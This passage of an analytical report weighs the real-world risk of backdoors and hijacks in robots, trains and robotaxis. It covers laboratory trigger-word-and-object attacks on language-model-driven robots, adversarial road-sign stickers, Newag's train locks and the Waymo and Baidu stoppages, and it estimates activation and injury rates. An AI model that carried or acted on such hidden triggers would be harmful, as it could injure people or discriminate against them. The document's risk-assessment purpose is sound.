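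*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported in July 2024 that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw. At the first hearing in August, the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. By March 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), Newag was claiming more than 6.4 million złoty in a Warsaw case, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in a Gdańsk case, mainly for damage to its reputation. Some of the claims are against individual members of Dragon Sector. The article reports no judgment in either case. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices.

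The outcome matters beyond railways, because a customer who suspects hidden code in a robot needs somebody willing to reverse-engineer its software. If Newag wins, such specialists will have to consider whether they can risk publishing what they find, and manufacturers will have less reason to fear discovery.

### Whether an AI model was ever at fault

Neither the hijacked vacuums nor the locked trains involved a backdoor in an AI model. The Ecovacs intruders operated the vacuums directly, and the Impuls locks were conditions written into ordinary control software. The Romo and Unitree cases, which were not malicious, also came from conventional security flaws, except for the spoken attack on the G1's language model. Laflamme mentions the G1's image-recognition models, which an attacker with root access could replace or backdoor. Paganini presents this only as a possibility.

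One reason may be that poisoning a model isn't worth the effort for an intruder who can already drive a vacuum or command a humanoid's motors, and so can cause harm at once. A hidden trigger is more useful to someone who wants to delay the harm and avoid suspicion, but the delay and concealment also make such an attack hard to confirm. The vacuum intrusions were obvious within minutes because the machines were shouting. The trains broke down for years before anyone read their software, and the breakdowns could be explained only because the software contained dates, distances and coordinates that a specialist could recognise. If a neural network had learned to stop the trains near certain workshops, Dragon Sector would have found millions of numbers, none of them recognisable as a workshop's location.

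Some robot accidents also have no public explanation. Xu Zikai, one of the researchers in the Hamburg talk, told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot, and that a four-legged robot had run into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao gives no cause for either accident. An ordinary malfunction is the most likely explanation, but to rule out a planted trigger, investigators would need the robot's software, its model and a recording of its visual input just before it lost control.

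## How severe the harm would be in practice

No published evidence links an injury to a backdoor in an AI model. We have to estimate how severe and how likely such an injury could be by combining evidence from laboratory attacks, break-ins through ordinary software, and accidental breakdowns. The table compares the main attacks and hidden locks.

| Case | Access needed | Trigger | What the machine did | Trials with the trigger, or known cases | Setting | Injury or loss |
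|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot shutdown | Prompt examples and an installed function | Word and object | Switched off its motors | 60 | Indoor track | None reported |
| JetBot collisions | Prompt examples and an installed function | Word and object | Left its lane, hit a car or failed to park | 60 | Indoor track | None reported |
| Full-size vehicle | Prompt examples and an installed function | Word and object | Hit cardboard boxes | 10 | Closed road | None reported |
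| Driving model | Training of the model | Object in the scene | Chose to accelerate | 50 | Written street scenes | None |
| Visual program | One installed function | Unclear | Coloured only white people | 10 | Test images | None outside the test |
| Household planner | Training of the soft prompt | Made-up word | Cut a toy hand | Not reported | Laboratory arm | None |
| Robot gripper | 4% of the training examples | Small cube | Dropped what it held | 200 | Laboratory arm | None reported |
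| Unitree humanoid | Firmware | Codeword | Punched a dummy | Not reported | Demonstration | None reported |
| Deebot vacuums | Owners' accounts and a way round a PIN | None (live control) | Shouted racial slurs, chased a dog | 3 homes | Private homes | Abuse and loss of privacy |
| Impuls trains | Control software | Idle time, place or date | Would not start | At least 4 trains | Railways and workshops | Cancelled services and penalties |

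The experiments injured nobody because the researchers used toy knives, cardboard boxes and low speeds, so the lack of injuries is not evidence that the same behaviour would be harmless near people. The confirmed losses come from the vacuums and the trains, where somebody had real access to machines in daily use. The biggest difference between these cases and the experiments is that the laboratory attackers could give themselves access.

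### From a poisoned part to an injury

For a backdoor like the JetBot's to hurt someone, a robot must contain the poisoned part, and its user must give a command that includes the trigger word while the trigger object is in view. The planted behaviour must then activate while someone is in the robot's way.

Take an invented fleet of 100,000 robots that each receive one command. Suppose 0.1% of them carry the poisoned part, 30% of commands contain the word, 1% of scenes contain the object, and the behaviour activates in 80% of the cases where word and object occur together. The expected number of activations in this round of commands is

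100,000 × 0.001 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.24

If the attacker puts the object in every scene, the 1% becomes 100% and the result rises to its upper limit of 24. Only 100 of the 100,000 robots carry the part, so an attacker who doesn't know where they are would have to place objects almost everywhere, or choose something that spreads without their help, such as the packaging of a popular product.

The multiplication is also valid only if the word and the object occur independently. An attacker could pick a word that people tend to use where the object is common. If the object appeared in 5% of the scenes in which someone used the word, the fleet would have 1.2 activations per round.

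A backdoor that needs no trigger word activates even more often. The scene trigger that Jiao and colleagues trained into driving models responds only to the surroundings, so the calculation no longer includes the 30%, and the result is 0.8.

Researchers have measured only one of these terms, activation, and only in small trials. Liu and colleagues also tested how well the JetBot attack worked with related and misspelled words, but did not measure how often people would use such words when talking to a robot. Nobody has measured how often a suitable object appears where robots work. The share of robots with a poisoned part is also unknown. The chance that an activation injures someone is unknown too, because no experiment put a person at risk.

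The unmeasured terms add far more uncertainty to the estimate of harm than the one measured term, the activation rate. For the full-size vehicle, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 49% to 94%, which changes the estimate by a factor of about two. The share of robots with the poisoned part could as easily be one in 100,000 as one in 100, a factor of 1,000. Another hundred trials on a test track would therefore hardly improve the estimate.

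A single round of commands also says little about a year. If each robot receives 20 commands a day, 0.24 activations per round become 4.8 a day, or about 1,750 a year. If one in ten injures somebody, that is 175 injuries. But someone would probably notice long before the year was over. Let h be the chance that an activation injures someone, and d the chance that it leads people to discover and remove the backdoor. The expected number of injuries before removal is then

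h / d

If each activation has a 10% chance of injuring someone (h) and a 1% chance of exposing the backdoor (d), the backdoor activates 100 times on average before anyone removes it, and injures 10 people. In the hypothetical fleet, this would take about three weeks. If the trigger were a hundred times rarer, it would take nearly six years, but the expected number of injuries would be the same. These figures assume that every activation is equally likely to expose the backdoor and that the repair reaches all the robots at once. Under those assumptions, a rarer trigger mostly gives the attacker more time before the backdoor is removed. A backdoor that looks like an ordinary malfunction does more damage because each activation is less likely to expose it.

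### Tests on cars that people can buy

The activation rate might not hold in a finished product. Researchers do not appear to have tested a backdoor in a car on sale, but they have tested a related attack, in which someone sticks a printed pattern on a road sign so that the car's camera software overlooks the sign. This attack exploits an ordinary weakness in the software, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the car.

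In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three such attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They designed the patterns on publicly available models because the carmakers' software is secret. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not show the sign on its display when it should have. They tested each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model three times.

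Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The attacks had averaged 51.6% in their original tests on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The two attacks had succeeded in only 18.9% and 46.1% of the inventors' own tests, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), also reported that its altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. These results are compatible because an attack can work reliably on one model of car and be useless against another. A demonstration on a single vehicle, like the one with the cardboard boxes, is therefore weak evidence about other vehicles.

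The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because they assumed that one model represents everything a brand sells and, to keep the cars anonymous, counted the sales of five brands although they tested only four. If the untested brand were Toyota, the largest of the five, leaving it out would lower the share to about 19%.

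They attribute much of the low success rate to memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still remembered it a minute after the researchers had removed it. To hide a sign from such a car, the pattern has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, a pattern has to work only once. If the approach to the sign contains n separate chances of recognition, and the pattern works with probability p at each, the two success rates are

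hiding: pⁿ  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has six chances to detect a sign, a pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance hides it all six times in only 53% of approaches. A pattern that produces a false sign 10% of the time at each chance does so at least once in 47% of approaches. In a test that took memory into account, one published method hid a sign from unfamiliar models in 12.4% of cases but produced a false one in 64.2%.

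Memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

The low success rate of stickers mostly doesn't carry over to backdoors. A sticker has to exploit a weakness that the car's secret software may not have, whereas a backdoor's author has put the planted behaviour into the software and can pick a trigger object that the car recognises well. Breaking into a carmaker's supply chain is much harder than printing a sticker, but that difficulty affects the first term of the chain, not activation.

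Repeated checks, on the other hand, could make a backdoor more dangerous, because recognising the trigger object once may be enough. In the example program that Liu and colleagues print for a driving robot, the planted function checks for the object repeatedly as the robot drives. If each check has a 30% chance of recognising the object and the checks are independent, five checks have an 83% chance of recognising it at least once. On a real approach, the checks would share the same poor light or awkward angle, so the gain would be smaller.

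A successful attack on sign recognition also does not necessarily cause an accident. Wang and colleagues measured what the car displayed, and a driver who looks at the road can still see the stop sign. In a car without a driver, the outcome would depend on its other sensors, its maps and its emergency braking, and none of these tests included them.

### When hundreds of robotaxis stop

Driverless taxis provide better evidence on consequences, because large numbers have stopped in real traffic without any attack. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. According to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. So many cars asked at once that evening that the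 answers came late, and cars stood waiting at junctions.

Waymo's data for the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages, and a company spokesperson said that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. That is an average of about two stops per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure, but this number counts stops rather than cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

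At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Neither SFCTA nor the news reports mention a resulting death or injury.

It is harder to say how much of the general gridlock was Waymo's fault. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo mainly blames the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, and notes that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Human drivers would certainly have caused long queues even without robotaxis. That defence doesn't apply to the blocked ambulance and fire crews, who had to get past particular Waymo cars.

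The remote workers were a bottleneck. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 of them for about 3,000 cars across the country. If a request takes m minutes, they can answer at most

70 × 60 / m

requests an hour, which is 2,100 if each takes two minutes and 840 if each takes five. Beyond that point the queue grows, and every other car that needs help has to wait too. A backdoor in part of a fleet could therefore immobilise cars that don't carry it, just by making the affected ones ask for help constantly. Waymo says it can bring in more staff when demand rises, and that it has since improved its staffing for major incidents and updated the cars' handling of dead signals.

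Most of the cars could still drive, which limited the damage. Waymo suspended the service after the mayor asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. People had to retrieve cars by hand only about 63 times. If an attacker had disabled the motors of all 800 cars, 20 tow trucks each moving one car an hour would have taken 40 hours to clear the streets.

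A failure in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 had effects closer to those of a shutdown attack. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped because of what the police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли* adds that one passenger was stuck among heavy lorries for over 90 minutes. The police reported no injuries. Dagens' *Mass robotaxi failure in Wuhan leaves passengers stranded* mentions minor collisions, but the other two accounts do not.

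Around a hundred vehicles stopped without warning, some in fast traffic, and apparently nobody was hurt. This suggests that drivers usually avoid a stationary car with its hazard lights on, but it doesn't prove that the risk is small. If each stop had a 1% chance of causing an injury, a hundred independent stops would still cause none about 37% of the time.

Stalled cars can also become harder to move. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some ran out of battery power, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Tow trucks had to remove several.

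These events are a fair model for a backdoor only if it stops all the cars at about the same time. A trigger object would normally stop cars one by one as each came across it, which would look like a series of ordinary breakdowns. A mass stoppage would require a trigger that reaches the whole fleet at once, such as a date or a message from a central server. The calendar lock on one of the Polish trains used a date as its trigger, but it affected only a single train.

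A single car can cause serious harm if it stops in the wrong place. In San Francisco, three of 1,593 stops are known to have caused obstructions, or about one in 530. An attacker who controls where a car stops wouldn't have to rely on chance and could choose the exit of a fire station. KQED notes that on 1 March 2026 a single Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, though no attacker was controlling the car.

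Waymo also told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the city. If the company's figure is right, the fleet probably prevents more injuries in a normal year than the December stoppages could have caused. But cars that share software can all make the same mistake on the same evening, which human drivers rarely do. Emergency services plan for the worst evening, so a good yearly average doesn't reassure them much.

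### Where discrimination fits

Engineers can rate damage like this using ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. They rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

A collision at road speed could be severe for safety because it can kill. A motor shutdown in a real car would rank high as operational damage even if the car rolled safely to the kerb, because the owner could no longer drive it. The shutdown's safety rating would depend on where the car stopped. The backdoored JetBot also secretly photographed passers-by, which is a privacy harm.

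Discrimination has no category of its own. For example, a backdoor could make a robotaxi drive past Black passengers. The car would still work and nobody would be injured. Each passenger would lose at most the price of another taxi, so the financial rating would be negligible. The privacy category might apply if the software guesses people's race, but the rating would then cover the guess and not the refusal to stop. An engineer who followed the four categories exactly could therefore rate the discrimination as a minor problem.

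The standard lets companies add their own categories if they document them, so a manufacturer could include unequal treatment, though it is doubtful that many would. The visual program that coloured only white people falls outside the standard because it isn't part of a vehicle.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last of these can cover discrimination without any physical injury.

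The legal severity of a discriminatory output depends on what the program's selection is used to decide, because there must be a breach of a legal obligation. If someone colours a holiday photograph at home and the program ignores the Black people in it, the result is insulting, but it's hard to see which obligation anyone has broken. If an employer used the same program with the same planted rule to pick out job applicants, EU law against racial discrimination in employment would apply.

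The definition also covers the other cases unevenly. The stoppages in San Francisco would hardly count as an irreversible disruption, since the streets were clear within days. The delayed ambulance would count if the delay had seriously harmed the patient, because the definition includes indirect harm. The locks on the Impuls trains disrupted a railway, but they would be excluded because they were conventional code and the definition covers only AI systems. The Act leaves most of the rules for cars to separate vehicle legislation, so its duty to report serious incidents may not apply to a robotaxi company.

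Neither scale is enough to judge a backdoor, because the standard's severity grades leave out discrimination and the Act, which includes it, only sorts incidents into serious and not serious. A manufacturer of home or security robots could combine them by adding fundamental rights to the standard as a fifth category and grading violations by what the person loses, so that a missed taxi ranks below a missed job and a wrongful arrest ranks above both.

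### Whether millions of users are at risk

Liu and colleagues write that their attack poses "serious risks for millions of downstream embodied agents". They argue this because most publicly available language models come from third parties, so a customer can't be sure what is in them. They do not count the robots that run on programs written by such models, or estimate how many of those could receive a poisoned part.

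There is a good argument that the harm could be severe. Machines increasingly share models, software and servers, so one fault in a shared part can expose all of them, as happened with DJI's vacuums. One or two altered demonstrations can be enough to plant a backdoor, and because backdoors are hard to tell from malfunctions, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. A dropped knife or a car that stops at the wrong moment could injure someone without great force or speed.

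The evidence against the claim mostly suggests that severe harm is unlikely, rather than impossible. This attack doesn't spread just because many people use the same model, since poisoned examples affect only the prompts that contain them. An attacker who can install code on a robot also has simpler ways to cause harm. And the machines in the experiments were far from ready for sale. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally wrote programs with mistakes such as endless loops even when none of its examples were poisoned, and robots with such faults would be hard to sell in large numbers.

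Too few robots are in use yet to support the claim either. If 0.1% of robots carried a poisoned part, a million affected robots would require a billion in use. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in March 2026, and Baidu had just over 1,000. Robot vacuums are far more common, but most of them don't run programs written by a language model.

On present evidence, "millions" is the number of people who might one day depend on shared models, not the number exposed to this attack now. That could change quickly if one supplier's planner ran a million household robots. A single poisoned update would then raise the share of affected robots from 0.1% to 100%. With the other invented values unchanged, the backdoor would activate 2,400 times across the fleet per round of commands, or 48,000 times a day at 20 commands per robot.

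Someone would notice such a backdoor almost immediately, so the harm would depend on how long the repair took. If one activation in ten injured someone, each day of delay would mean another 4,800 injuries. DJI took about two weeks to repair its vacuums, and Unitree took months to fix the UniPwn vulnerability. The supplier of a million-robot fleet would need a way to stop all of the robots safely on the first day.
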